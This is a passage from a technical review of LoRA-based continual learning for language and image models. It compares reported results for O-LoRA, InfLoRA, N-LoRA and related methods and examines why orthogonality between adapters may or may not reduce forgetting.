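| Four classification, one order | Qwen3-8B | Wang, Su and Ma, 2026 | 79.8 | 2.7 | – | – | – |
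| 15 classification | T5-Large | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 69.6 | – | – | – | 76.5 |
| 15 classification, one order | T5-Large | Liang and Li, 2025 | 71.0 | 3.7 | 75.2 | 4.2 | – |
| 15 classification, one order | T5-XL | Liang and Li, 2025 | 73.8 | 2.7 | 80.2 | 2.1 | – |
| 15 classification | T5-Large | Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026 | 72.2 | – | – | – | – |
| SuperNI, one order | T5-Large | Liang and Li, 2025 | 26.4 | 19.2 | 39.8 | 7.6 | – |
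| SuperNI, one order | T5-XL | Liang and Li, 2025 | 36.5 | 11.4 | 45.6 | 5.6 | – |
| SuperNI, one order | Llama-2-13B | Liang and Li, 2025 | 43.9 | 14.2 | 43.6 | 14.9 | – |
| SuperNI | Qwen3-8B | *Making LoRA Identifiable*, 2026 | 34.8 | – | – | – | – |
| TRACE | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | 41.3 | 6.2 | – | – | 52.3 |
| TRACE | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Liang and Li, 2025 | 41.0 | 8.1 | 47.7 | 2.3 | – |
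| TRACE | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 52.0 | 8.1 | – | – | – |

In the 2023 experiments with T5-Large, O-LoRA finished 4.2 points below joint training on four tasks and 6.9 points below it on fifteen. The gap on four tasks was smaller for larger models, at 1.3 points for T5-XL and 1.0 for LLaMA-7B. T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters, scored higher than LLaMA-7B (78.6 against 76.1), but it also scored higher under joint training, where the model trains on all the tasks at once and has no earlier ones to forget. Wang and colleagues suggested, based on the O-LoRA scores, that encoder-decoder models such as T5 may resist forgetting better. The gaps to joint training don't support this, since LLaMA-7B's was slightly smaller than T5-XL's.

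InfLoRA has a higher AP than O-LoRA in every row that includes both, except Llama-2-13B, where they are about equal. InfLoRA's designers produced all these comparisons. Qiao and Mahdavi, who had no stake in either method, found that O-LoRA did better than InfLoRA on the 15-task benchmark and on SuperNI with Llama-2-7B-chat. So it is not clear that InfLoRA is generally better for language models.

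### Why generation tasks are harder to retain

In Liang and Li's T5-Large runs, every method without gates that they tested on both benchmarks forgot more on SuperNI than on the 15 classification tasks. For a single adapter trained throughout, FT was 47.6 on SuperNI and 27.6 on classification. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because they used rank 4 for SuperNI and rank 8 for classification, and the two benchmarks' scores measure different things. But there are good reasons to expect such a gap.

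A classification score changes only when the model's preferred label changes. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 before training on a new task and 0.6 afterwards, its answer is still correct. A generated answer has many points where the model can go wrong, and an early change affects everything that follows. If each word had an independent 1% chance of changing, a one-word label would stay the same 99% of the time, but a 50-word summary would do so only 61% of the time. Rouge-L tolerates some changes of wording, so the real difference is smaller.

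Answer format probably matters more. Classification prompts list the permitted labels, which indicate what kind of answer to give. Summarization prompts give less guidance, so a model recently trained to reply with one word may do so again. Both SuperNI orders end with emotion classification, which trains the model to give one-word answers. A one-word answer to a summarization prompt would score close to zero on Rouge-L.

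Zhang and colleagues trained a single adapter for Vicuna-7B on the TRACE tasks and measured how far the score on each task fell. Meeting summaries fell from 62.6 to 16.0, by far the largest loss. Python completion, which is also a generation task, lost only 10.1 points, while classifying central bank statements lost 21.2, so the type of task is not the only cause. Replaying old examples kept the meeting summaries score at 56.6, which shows that the model could retain most of this skill alongside the others if it kept training on examples of it.

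### A baseline that failed to train

O-LoRA's apparent advantage depends heavily on what it is compared with. The next table gives final averages for T5-Large on two orders of the 15 tasks, one starting with MNLI and the other with Yelp.

| Source | MNLI first: single adapter | MNLI first: O-LoRA | Yelp first: single adapter | Yelp first: O-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 2.3 | 72.3 | 1.9 | 71.6 |
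| Liang and Li, 2025 | 49.5 | 71.0 | 33.8 | 71.2 |
| Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026 | 56.7 | 71.6 | 15.9 | 75.8 |

O-LoRA's scores are fairly consistent across the three papers, but the single adapter's are not. On the task order that starts with MNLI, O-LoRA leads the single adapter by 70 points in the first paper and 15 in the last.

Forgetting cannot explain the 2023 LoRA baseline's low scores. On a third task order, it averaged 0.6% over 15 tasks. Its scores therefore added up to only 9 percentage points, so it can't have scored above 9% even on Yahoo Answers, the task it had just finished learning. The training run must have failed, or the model's answers were in a form that the scoring did not accept. Later papers still report its overall average of 1.6% as a baseline, which makes ordinary LoRA appear ineffective.

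### Errors in copied results

Copying baseline scores from earlier papers saves computation but can also spread mistakes. Liu and colleagues reprint the failed baseline with its scores shifted by one column, so the old average of 1.6 appears as the score for one task order. They then average the shifted scores and report 1.4. Zhang and colleagues list O-LoRA's 76.1 under Llama-2-7B, although the 2023 experiment used the original LLaMA.

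Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2025), in *Sculpting Subspaces*, fine-tune all weights while projecting updates away from each matrix's leading singular directions. Their TRACE comparison lists O-LoRA's backward transfer as +6.2, which would mean that old tasks improved. The original 6.2 was almost certainly a loss, because the same table in *TRACE* lists full fine-tuning's loss of 8.3 points without a minus sign. Nayak and colleagues report 7.1 for their own method and call it a higher backward transfer than O-LoRA's. They also pair full fine-tuning's average of 23.0, from a run with 500 examples per task, with the loss of 8.3 from a run with 5000. The larger run averaged 48.7, slightly above the 48.4 they report for their method.

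The formula for best scores can sometimes show that a reported average and drop are inconsistent. In their paper on GORP, Wang, Lyu and colleagues report an average of 69.6 for O-LoRA on the 15 tasks, the same as in the 2023 O-LoRA paper, and an average drop of 16.4 points. If both numbers came from one run, its best scores would have averaged about 85, but separately trained models reach only about 78. Most likely, the average came from the O-LoRA paper and the drop from a new run.

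### Unequal training and tuning

Methods compared in the same table have often had different amounts of training, as GainLoRA and its rivals did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained for three to seven epochs per task on TRACE, while GORP's published result used one. Their results on the four classification tasks show how much such differences can affect scores. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, their single adapter averaged 85.6 without any protection against forgetting, higher than every published result they list, including O-LoRA's 76.1 and SLAO's 80.4. Qiao and Mahdavi had obtained only 76.0 with a single adapter on the same model and benchmark. A new method could therefore beat all the published scores just by using the better training setup.

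The amount of training data can matter just as much. O-LoRA's score of 41.3 in *TRACE* comes from training on 500 examples per task, a tenth of the full training set. Full fine-tuning's score more than doubled when it was trained on all 5000. The fair comparison for O-LoRA is joint training on the same 500 examples per task, which scored 52.3.

Tuning is another source of unfairness. Wang, Han and colleagues reused the 2023 O-LoRA penalty weights, which varied by task and task order, so their O-LoRA score of 72.2 has the same unrealistic advantage as the original. Their method, which relaxes the orthogonality penalty between similar tasks, averaged 72.8. O-LoRA's score for one task order differs by more than 4 points between the 2023 paper and theirs, so a gain of 0.6 is not good evidence that their method is better.

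### A weak per-task baseline and a claim of 24%

Training a separate model for each task should give a strong reference score, because no later task can cause forgetting. In the 2023 experiments, separate models averaged only 70.0 on the four classification tasks, well below O-LoRA's 75.8. Wang and colleagues conclude that O-LoRA uses knowledge from earlier tasks to learn new ones. Liu and colleagues trained a separate LoRA adapter for each task on T5-Large and got 81.4. O-LoRA is 5.6 points below that score, so this comparison gives no evidence of helpful transfer. On the 15-task benchmark, the two papers report similar scores for separate models, 78.1 and 77.5, so the discrepancy seems specific to the four-task benchmark.

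The preprint of the O-LoRA paper also claims an improvement of "over 24%" over LFPT5, a method that trains a soft prompt and generates examples of old tasks for replay. In the results table, LFPT5 averaged 72.7 on the four tasks and O-LoRA averaged 75.8, a gain of 3.1 points, or about 4%. O-LoRA's relative gain over L2P, another prompt method, is 24.9%, so the preprint may name the wrong baseline. LFPT5 beat O-LoRA on one of the three task orders, by 77.9 to 76.3.

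### Results on newer models

Most of this evidence comes from old models. Twelve of the 15 rows in the main table use T5, the first LLaMA or Llama-2, as do all the InfLoRA scores. Some papers from 2026 still rely on these models, including one that Wang, Han and colleagues presented in July with experiments on T5-Large and Llama-2-7B.

The newer models in the table are Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, from 2024, and Qwen3-8B, from 2025. O-LoRA scored about 10 points higher on TRACE with Mistral than with Llama-2, but its backward transfer was no better. A single adapter already averaged 46.9 with Mistral, with a loss of 11.4 points, so O-LoRA improved the average by only 5.1 points. Zhang and colleagues took O-LoRA's Mistral score from earlier work instead of running a new test.

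With Qwen3-8B, O-LoRA forgot only 2.7 points on one order of the four classification tasks, but its SuperNI average of 34.8 was below the 39.4 that Liang and Li obtained with the much older Llama-2-7B. A newer model should not be worse at these tasks, so the difference probably comes from the training setup or the choice of tasks. To find out whether newer models forget less, researchers would need to run old and new models with the same data, training time and scoring.

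## Testing whether orthogonality is what reduces forgetting

O-LoRA changes ordinary LoRA training in two ways. It gives each task its own adapter and freezes the earlier ones, and it penalizes overlap between the new adapter and the old ones. Wang and colleagues also trained separate frozen adapters without the penalty, so their 2023 results show how much each change adds to average performance.

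| Tasks and model | One shared adapter | Separate frozen adapters | Frozen adapters with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks, T5-Large | 43.7 | 66.4 | 75.8 |
| 15 tasks, T5-Large | 1.6 | 61.2 | 69.6 |
| Four tasks in one order, LLaMA-7B | 46.7 | 33.1 | 76.8 |

With T5-Large on four tasks, freezing added 22.7 points and the penalty 9.4, so freezing accounts for 71% of the gain. Its share appears larger on 15 tasks only because the shared adapter failed to train. Wang, Han and colleagues got an average of 41.8 from a shared adapter on the same model and task orders. With that baseline, freezing would add 19.4 points and the penalty 8.4. The penalty's contribution is fairly steady, ranging from 6.3 to 10.8 points across the six task orders.

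The LLaMA-7B result doesn't fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and then on the four tasks. Freezing alone lowered the score by 13.6 points, and the penalty raised it by 43.7. The result comes from a single task order, but it shows that freezing does not always contribute most. O-LoRA's total gain may also be small when the baseline is well trained. In Qiao and Mahdavi's runs with Llama-2-7B-chat, O-LoRA beat a shared adapter by only 1.2 points on the four tasks.

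Wu compared shared and separate adapters, without any penalty, on a current model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters outside its lookup memory. The model learned to inflect words in seven languages, one after another. Accuracy on the first six languages later fell by an average of 11.7 points with a shared adapter and 7.0 points with a new adapter for each language. Wu used one random seed and 64 test words per language, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

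There are two good reasons why separate adapters should help. If training changes a shared adapter's matrices by δA and δB, its product changes by

B·δA + δB·A + δB·δA.

In the middle term, A still projects inputs onto the directions it learned for earlier tasks, so old inputs activate the new changes to B. A fresh adapter leaves the old product unchanged and starts with a new random A, which projects inputs onto mostly different directions. The frozen adapters in the table therefore have some separation between tasks even without a penalty. Separate adapters also have more capacity. After 15 tasks at rank 8, their sum can have rank 120, while a shared adapter is still limited to rank 8.

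### Random adapters are already nearly orthogonal

The overlap between two reading matrices, each with r orthonormal rows, is the sum of the squared dot products between every row of one and every row of the other. It is 0 if the two matrices' rows span orthogonal subspaces and r if they span the same subspace.

For random subspaces, the expected value follows from symmetry. The squared components of a random unit vector along d orthonormal axes add up to 1, so each has an expected value of 1/d. There are r² pairs of rows, which gives an expected overlap of

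r²/d.

At r = 8 and d = 4096, the expected overlap is 64/4096, or about 0.016 out of a possible 8. T5-Large has only 1024 inputs per layer, so its expected overlap is 0.0625, still less than 1% of the maximum.

Even a perfect penalty could therefore remove very little overlap between two adapters that stay close to their random starting points. There is more overlap to remove later in a long sequence. By the fifteenth task, 14 old adapters of rank 8 span up to 112 directions. In T5-Large, a random new adapter would have about 11% of its squared length in their combined span, compared with 2.7% in a model with 4096 inputs. *LoRI* (2025) uses the same geometry to combine adapters without a penalty, by freezing each reading matrix at random values.

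Training can make adapters less orthogonal. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Reading*, trained 150 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on a different Wikipedia article and questions about it. They flattened the updates into vectors and computed the cosine between every pair. The mean was 0.0066, almost four times the 0.0018 they would expect from random reading matrices alone, and no pair exceeded 0.013. The adapters had moved towards shared input directions but were still almost orthogonal.

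The reference value of 0.0018 assumes that both adapters receive identical gradients, so two adapters could learn the same thing from the same data and still look almost orthogonal because they started from different random values. The adapters' behaviour supports this. With an article in the prompt, an adapter trained on a different article gave 82% as much improvement as the article's own adapter. Although their updates were nearly orthogonal, the adapters had mostly learned the same skill of extracting answers from a text.

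Small overlaps could still matter if they fall on directions along which old inputs have especially large components. O-LoRA's penalty may reduce forgetting by keeping new adapters off those directions, but the protection would then come from orthogonality to old inputs, not to old adapters.

The InfLoRA ablation on images separates orthogonality to old inputs from orthogonality between adapters better than any O-LoRA experiment does. With 20 tasks, making frozen random reading matrices orthogonal to the old inputs raised accuracy by 12.6 points. Such matrices are nearly orthogonal to one another with or without this constraint, so orthogonality between adapters cannot explain the gain.

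Studies of merging separately trained adapters give mixed results. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that merged adapters are significantly less accurate when they are less orthogonal. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) enforced strict orthogonality between the outputs of image-generation adapters, such as one for an object and one for a style. This removed direct interference but did not separate the concepts as earlier work had suggested it would. Neither result settles what happens in sequential training, where each adapter learns on top of the previous ones.

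### N-LoRA and the argument from collisions

In *Is Parameter Collision Hindering Continual Learning in LLMs?*, Yang, Ning and colleagues (2024) argue that orthogonality is the wrong target. Two updates can be orthogonal and still change the same weights, just as the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal but both change both coordinates. Yang and colleagues call it a collision when two tasks' updates are both nonzero at the same position in a weight matrix, and they propose to reduce forgetting by making collisions rare.

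Their method, N-LoRA, trains a new adapter for each task, freezes the old ones and uses the loss

L = L_task + λ Σ |(BA)ⱼₖ|,

where the sum runs over all entries of the update. This ℓ1 penalty pushes small entries towards zero. If 10% of the entries in each of two updates are nonzero, at independent positions, the updates collide at only 1% of positions. The penalty contains no information about earlier tasks, so the trainer doesn't need to store old reading matrices, but it also cannot steer the new adapter away from positions that earlier tasks used.

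With T5-Large, N-LoRA averaged 78.8 on four tasks and 72.4 on 15, compared with 75.8 and 69.6 for O-LoRA. With LLaMA-7B, N-LoRA scored 77.6 and O-LoRA scored 76.1. Average forgetting across the T5-Large benchmarks and orders was 2.37% for N-LoRA and 4.20% for O-LoRA. N-LoRA even had a lower summed overlap between the factors, which O-LoRA's penalty is meant to reduce, at 6.47 compared with 26.38.

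The comparison may favour N-LoRA. Yang and colleagues trained it for ten epochs per task on T5-Large. They say they ran O-LoRA themselves, but all six of its scores match those Wang and colleagues obtained with one epoch. Yang and colleagues also varied λ between 0.4 and 1.8 across the 15-task orders, and by task within one of them. If the scores and forgetting rates come from the same runs, lower forgetting explains only about half of N-LoRA's advantage. The rest comes from learning the tasks better initially, which longer training could explain.

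### Where the theorem fails

Yang and colleagues support their method with a theorem that two updates without collisions, meaning that no position is nonzero in both, must satisfy ΔW₁ᵀΔW₂ = 0. The theorem is false. If ΔW₁ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and ΔW₂ has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), the updates do not collide, but ΔW₁ᵀΔW₂ has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0).

The proof mishandles columns. Entry (i, j) of ΔW₁ᵀΔW₂ is the dot product of column i of ΔW₁ with column j of ΔW₂. If there are no collisions, this is zero when i = j, because every term then has a zero factor, but it can be nonzero when i ≠ j. The absence of collisions therefore guarantees that the elementwise inner product, the sum of ΔW₁[a, b]ΔW₂[a, b] over all positions, is zero, but not that ΔW₁ᵀΔW₂ is.

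Even a correct theorem would not guarantee that the model remembers. Suppose ΔW₂ instead has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). It doesn't collide with ΔW₁, and this time ΔW₁ᵀΔW₂ is zero. For the old input (1, 0), the first update contributes (1, 0) to the output. The second update changes that contribution to (1, 1) because the old input also activates the new update's weights, even though the two updates use different weights.

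### Fewer collisions or smaller updates?

The ℓ1 penalty also makes the whole update smaller. Halving ΔW halves ΔWh, the change to an old output in that layer, wherever the nonzero entries of ΔW are. N-LoRA might forget less simply because it changes the model less.

Yang and colleagues measured an average nuclear norm of 6.80 for O-LoRA's updates and 0.14 for N-LoRA's after the first of the four tasks. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, so it depends on scale. Yang and colleagues interpret it as the number of subspaces each method uses, but a rank-8 update whose singular values are all 0.0175 has a nuclear norm of 0.14 even though it uses eight directions. The measurement mainly shows that N-LoRA's updates were about 49 times smaller.

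Their measure of orthogonality between updates also depends on the updates' scale. It adds up the sizes of the products ΔWₜᵀΔWᵢ, and its average fell from 55.96 with O-LoRA to 0.14 with N-LoRA, a factor of 400. Shrinking both updates 49-fold without changing their directions would reduce it by a factor of about 2400, which is more than enough to explain the apparent improvement in orthogonality.

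Yang and colleagues have some evidence that N-LoRA changes the shape of the updates as well as their size. N-LoRA's updates were much sparser than O-LoRA's on a measure that ignores scale. Their ablation also shows that penalizing the product BA works better than penalizing A, B or both separately. However, they did not compare N-LoRA with a penalty that makes updates equally small without making them sparse. That comparison, with the same training time, would show whether collisions matter.

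Other work makes the size explanation plausible. *Resolving Conflicts in Lifelong Learning via Aligning Updates in Subspaces* (2025) finds that severe forgetting is associated with large parameter shifts, particularly large updates of opposite sign. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) notes that many studies have reduced forgetting by limiting how far fine-tuning moves a model from its pretrained weights. Cao and Wu show that a method can do well without avoiding collisions. Their method, OLieRA, multiplies almost every weight by a factor other than 1, so its tasks collide almost everywhere, but it scored slightly higher than N-LoRA on both benchmarks.

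*JumpLoRA* (Dragomir, Pintilie and colleagues, 2026) tests the collision idea more directly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the entries of BA are rarely exactly zero, so N-LoRA's collision rate depends on which entries are counted as zero. JumpLoRA creates true zeros by gradually removing entries below a threshold. It sets the threshold after some ordinary training, so that the number of entries above it equals the number of parameters in A and B, and the threshold continues to adapt as training proceeds. For a 1024 × 1024 matrix at rank 8, the initial threshold keeps one entry in 64. Two such updates with independent positions would collide at about one position in 4096.

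Dragomir and colleagues report that thresholding significantly improved frozen adapters trained without an orthogonality penalty and also outperformed *ELLA*. Unlike the ℓ1 penalty, the threshold doesn't shrink the entries it keeps. But removing the other entries still makes the update smaller, so a proper control would use equally sparse adapters whose nonzero entries are in the same positions as one another. Thresholding can also destroy orthogonality to old inputs. If one row of BA is (1, −0.1), the old input (0.1, 1) gives an output of zero. After the threshold removes −0.1, the same input gives 0.1.

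### The study of subspace angles

Steele tested O-LoRA on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, using a ViT-Base image model and rank-8 adapters. Forgetting was 13.5 points with ordinary LoRA and 12.9 with O-LoRA, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.73). The smallest angle between the tasks' gradient subspaces averaged about 60 degrees with either method. Steele concludes that O-LoRA offers little benefit when tasks are already well separated.

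This is weak evidence against orthogonality, because the orthogonality penalty barely changed the angle and the experiment had only five runs per method. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published standard deviations runs from about 4.5 points less forgetting with O-LoRA to 3.3 points more, so a useful benefit is still possible. In the same experiment, a penalty on changing weights that earlier tasks depended on cut forgetting to 9.0 points. Steele describes this as a form of orthogonalization, but the penalty limits how much important weights change and does not require updates to be orthogonal.

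Steele also proposes a formula for forgetting,

F = α(1 − cos²θ) + β,

where θ is the smallest angle between two tasks' gradient subspaces. On synthetic tasks, the best fit was α = 1.93 and β = −0.07, with a correlation of 0.994. Since α is positive, the formula predicts the least forgetting when the subspaces share a direction and the most when they are orthogonal. This is the reverse of the usual account, and taken literally it would mean that O-LoRA makes forgetting worse.

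Steele's explanation is that more diverse tasks are also harder and easier to forget. That could be true of real datasets, but it does not fit the synthetic tasks well, because Steele set their angles directly and describes no accompanying change in difficulty. The derivation first bounds forgetting by a term proportional to cos θ, which falls as the angle grows, plus a term for curvature. The next line then replaces cos θ with 1 − cos²θ, which rises with the angle, without a valid reason.

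The real data don't show whether forgetting rises or falls as the angle increases. Across pairs of CIFAR-100 tasks, the correlation between angle and forgetting was −0.507, which agrees with the usual account. Steele attributes this to differences in task difficulty and reports a positive correlation of 0.525 when analyzing the layers separately. With only eight to ten task pairs, either figure could be far from the true value; for a correlation of 0.5 among eight pairs, Steele gives an interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.9.

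### Forgetting follows changes on the old inputs

Wu gives a formula that explains why comparisons between adapters are unreliable. Write the new update as a sum of singular directions, ΔW = Σ σⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ, where vⱼ is an input direction, uⱼ is an output direction and σⱼ is the strength of the pair. If the columns of H are the old inputs to the layer, the total squared change in their outputs is

‖ΔWH‖² = Σ σⱼ² ‖vⱼᵀH‖².

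The damage thus depends on the strength of each direction, σⱼ, and the size of the old inputs' projection onto it, vⱼᵀH. A direction with strength 1 and projection 0.1 changes the output as much as one with strength 0.1 and projection 1. N-LoRA reduces the strengths, and InfLoRA reduces the projections. The old adapters do not appear in the formula, so O-LoRA reduces the projections only to the extent that those adapters indicate where the old inputs lie.

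The formula covers a single layer. To measure the effect on the whole model, Wu recorded the model's final representations of each task's inputs just after it had learned the task and again at the end of the sequence. Loss on a task tended to rise more when these representations had moved further, with a rank correlation of 0.85 across 18 combinations of task and training method, and 0.71 in a similar experiment with Llama-3-8B. How far the representations of general mathematics and code inputs moved did not predict which method led to the most forgetting.

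Some correlation is unavoidable because the output layer was frozen, so the loss could change only if the final representations did. The direction of that change also matters, because an answer changes only when the shift favours a competing word by more than the correct word's original lead. The result comes from one seed and one task order, and Wu did not train any orthogonal adapters. It supports using changes on old inputs as a better guide to forgetting, but it does not show how well O-LoRA or InfLoRA reduces those changes.

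One of Wu's three training methods also tests the collision argument. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next contains a large table of vectors that it looks up by short sequences of tokens. The method trained only the table rows that the current task used, between 51,018 and 149,809 per task. No task shared more than 4,911 rows with earlier ones, which is less than a tenth of even the smallest task's rows. Yet the loss on old tasks rose by an average of 0.305, about the same as the 0.300 for a shared adapter. The shared rows included those for the prompt template, which the model looks up for every example, so a few collisions were enough to affect every old input and cause forgetting.

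### Janus-LoRA: when projection fails to make the update orthogonal

*Janus-LoRA* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines one way an update intended to be orthogonal to old inputs can fail to be. The method projects the gradient for the full weight matrix away from the old inputs, but LoRA then has to turn that gradient into separate changes to A and B. The term δB·A responds to the same inputs as A. If A started with random values, it still responds to some of the old inputs, so the combined update is no longer orthogonal to them.

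Their remedy, Gradient Rectification, first finds the δA that makes B·δA best match the projected update, then chooses δB to fit the remainder. They tested it on ImageNet-R, split into ten tasks, with and without the projection.

| Version | Final accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 64.24 | −21.85 |
| Rectification only | 70.20 | −14.01 |
| Projection only | 71.82 | −10.13 |
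| Projection and rectification | 74.39 | −4.43 |
| Both, plus a loss that separates new classes from old | 75.78 | −6.05 |

Projection more than halved forgetting, which is good evidence that avoiding old inputs helps. When Chen and colleagues raised the number of protected directions from 25 to 100, backward transfer in the full method improved from −7.41 to −4.14, with a slight loss of accuracy. But rectification, which changes how LoRA converts gradients into updates, reduced forgetting by 7.8 points on its own, without protecting any old inputs. Orthogonality therefore doesn't explain the whole improvement.

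Chen and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they write that rectification makes the final update truly orthogonal. Suppose the first input coordinate is protected, A is the single row (1, 1) and the remaining update to fit is (0, 1). The best fit of the form δB·A is (0.5, 0.5), which still puts weight on the protected coordinate. Their measurements also show that rectification greatly reduces the interference but does not eliminate it. InfLoRA avoids this problem by freezing its reading matrix.

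The version with the least forgetting was not the most accurate. Adding the loss that separates new classes from old increased forgetting by 1.6 points but raised final accuracy by 1.4, because the model learned the new tasks better.

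## Deciding how much separation to impose

Anyone training with orthogonal adapters has to choose how strictly to separate the tasks. Strict separation protects old tasks best, but it prevents training on later tasks from using any of the protected directions, even those that would help the model learn.

### How many tasks fit

A layer with d inputs has at most d mutually orthogonal input directions, so if each adapter uses r directions of its own, at most d/r adapters fit.

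| Inputs per layer | Directions per task | Tasks that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1024 | 8 | 128 |
| 1024 | 16 | 64 |
| 4096 | 8 | 512 |
| 4096 | 64 | 64 |
| 4096 | 200 | 20 |

The first four rows apply to O-LoRA, which separates adapters from one another. The last row applies to methods such as InfLoRA that store the directions of old inputs, and assumes each task adds 200 directions. A task's inputs may occupy hundreds of directions, so these methods run out of unused directions much sooner than O-LoRA.

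Adapters trained separately on related tasks overlap when no constraint keeps them apart. In *LoRASpace*, Sathiyalogeswaran, De Silva and colleagues (2026) stacked the adapters in several collections and counted the directions needed to keep 99% of their squared size. For 48 adapters trained on related language tasks, the count was about 62% of their summed ranks, compared with 96% for a collection chosen for its diversity. At 62%, a layer could hold about 1.6 times as many adapters as d/r suggests, but only if related adapters may share directions, which O-LoRA's penalty discourages.

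### What happens near the limit

Strict separation heavily restricts new updates long before old adapters use up all the input directions. If k old adapters of rank r read random directions in a d-dimensional input space, a new update would on average have a fraction kr/d of its squared norm in the subspace they occupy. Strict separation removes that part of the update, even if it would have been useful. With 1024 input dimensions and rank 8, the fraction reaches half after 64 adapters.

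O-LoRA and InfLoRA fail differently once earlier tasks have used all the available dimensions. When 128 rank-8 adapters span all 1024 dimensions, O-LoRA's penalty on the next adapter can't reach zero unless its input projection A is zero. Training can leave some overlap, which puts old tasks at risk, or lower the penalty by rescaling the adapter. With InfLoRA, almost no input directions remain available to A, so the old tasks stay protected but the model can't learn the new one.

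An image experiment with hard projections followed the second pattern. In *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (2026), each task was to make the model forget part of its training data. The free space shrank steadily for about 15 tasks, then levelled off at about 23 dimensions. After that, the model made little progress in forgetting more data, but its accuracy on the data it was meant to keep held up until after the 24th task.

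Examples of language models running out of room for new adapters are harder to find. In *Beyond Endpoint Scores*, Choi (2026) trained O-LoRA on 24 monthly batches of changed facts from Wikidata. The new adapter's total overlap with earlier ones rose from 0.0020 in month 2 to 0.0476 in month 23, which Choi considers consistent with growing pressure on the space. But the number of earlier adapters rose from 1 to 22 over the same period, so the overlap per earlier adapter hardly changed (0.0020 against 0.0022), and the total rose as one would expect from adding up more adapters. O-LoRA also retained slightly fewer facts than a single adapter trained throughout (64.4% against 65.7%), so separation brought no benefit on this stream of similar updates.

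*Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* reports that the fullest layer still had about 314 free directions after ten varied tasks. However, the paper counts a direction as free if the model's weights are weak along it, and old inputs may still be large along some of these directions.

### Ways to save room

With O-LoRA, halving the rank doubles the number of adapters that fit. The right rank depends on how much the model must learn from each task. Simple classification loses little at rank 2, but memorizing facts requires a higher rank. When Choi trained Llama-3.2-1B on the accumulated Wikidata changes, replaying all earlier batches each month, retention rose from 84.6% at rank 8 to 97.9% at rank 72. But the higher rank also reduced accuracy on unchanged facts, which were outside the training data, from 73.9% to 68.2%.

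A higher rank can also increase forgetting. In the robot-control experiments of *OrthoSkillVLA* (2026), forgetting was 0.17 at rank 32, 0.13 at rank 64 and 0.29 at rank 96. The final success rate dropped from 83.5% at rank 64 to 74.1% at rank 96. The method chooses reading directions from the new task's gradient, strongest first, so the extra directions at rank 96 were the least useful.

In InfLoRA, the energy threshold ε controls how quickly earlier tasks use up the directions available to new ones, while the adapter rank has little effect. Lowering ε from 0.98 to 0.95 means storing fewer directions, but the unprotected part of an old input vector can then reach about 22% of the vector's typical length instead of 14%.

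A trainer can also limit the number of stored directions. In *FOGO*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) propose an optimizer that stores past update directions, and one version protects at most half of each layer's dimensions. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, raising the limit to 95% improved accuracy by less than one point, so a fairly tight limit may reduce accuracy only slightly.

Lowering O-LoRA's penalty weight λ lets a new adapter reuse directions that earlier adapters occupy, without adding unused ones. This reuse helps the new adapter learn but weakens the protection of old tasks.

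### What separation costs in learning

Nguyen and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on eight SuperNI tasks in sequence. Besides O-LoRA and InfLoRA, they tested a mixture of eight LoRA adapters that kept training throughout the sequence, with AdamW (the usual optimizer), Muon or FOGO. The last column below is the average of best scores, calculated as AP + FT × (T − 1)/T.

| Method | First task, final score | Other seven, final average | AP | FT | Average of best scores |
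|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 8.6 | 52.6 | 47.1 | 5.2 | 51.6 |
| Muon | 13.2 | 53.7 | 48.6 | 6.1 | 54.0 |
| FOGO | 16.1 | 55.3 | 50.4 | 3.9 | 53.8 |
| O-LoRA | 36.2 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 1.2 | 51.2 |
| InfLoRA | 28.3 | 50.0 | 47.3 | 1.8 | 48.9 |

O-LoRA and InfLoRA kept far more of the first task than the other methods. Nguyen and colleagues write that InfLoRA nevertheless had the lowest AP, below AdamW, but in their table it is slightly above AdamW, at 47.3 against 47.1. InfLoRA was lowest only on the seven later tasks, where one would expect a loss of plasticity to appear.

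The formula implies that separation raises AP only if the reduction in FT, multiplied by (T − 1)/T, is larger than the drop in the average of best scores. Compared with AdamW, InfLoRA gained 3.0 points from forgetting less and lost 2.7 from learning less, while O-LoRA gained 3.5 and lost 0.5.

O-LoRA still had room after eight tasks, so a lack of room cannot explain its small loss. InfLoRA's larger loss may come from its frozen reading matrix or from the directions it removed. The mixture may also have had more capacity than the single adapters. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so differences of a point or two are uncertain.

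### When tasks could share directions

In the paper on CoDe-LoRA, Liu and colleagues give a formula for what strict separation throws away. Let ΔW* be the update that training would find without a constraint, and let P be the projection onto the space that earlier adapters read. The discarded share of the update's squared size is

ρ = ‖ΔW*P‖² / ‖ΔW*‖².

If one row of the update is (3, 4) and an earlier adapter uses the first coordinate, strict separation reduces the row to (0, 4) and discards 36% of its squared norm.

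In a four-task experiment with rank-10 adapters, the overlap ρ with earlier adapters was a little over 5% without the orthogonality penalty. With 1024 inputs, random directions would give about 1% after one earlier adapter and 3% after three, so the tasks did reuse some directions. Removing the penalty raised forward transfer, measured here as accuracy on the next task before training on it, from 43.7 to 49.5. That result comes from one task order and one seed, and a better start matters less if the model is about to train on the task. In the 2023 O-LoRA experiments, final average accuracy was lower without the penalty.

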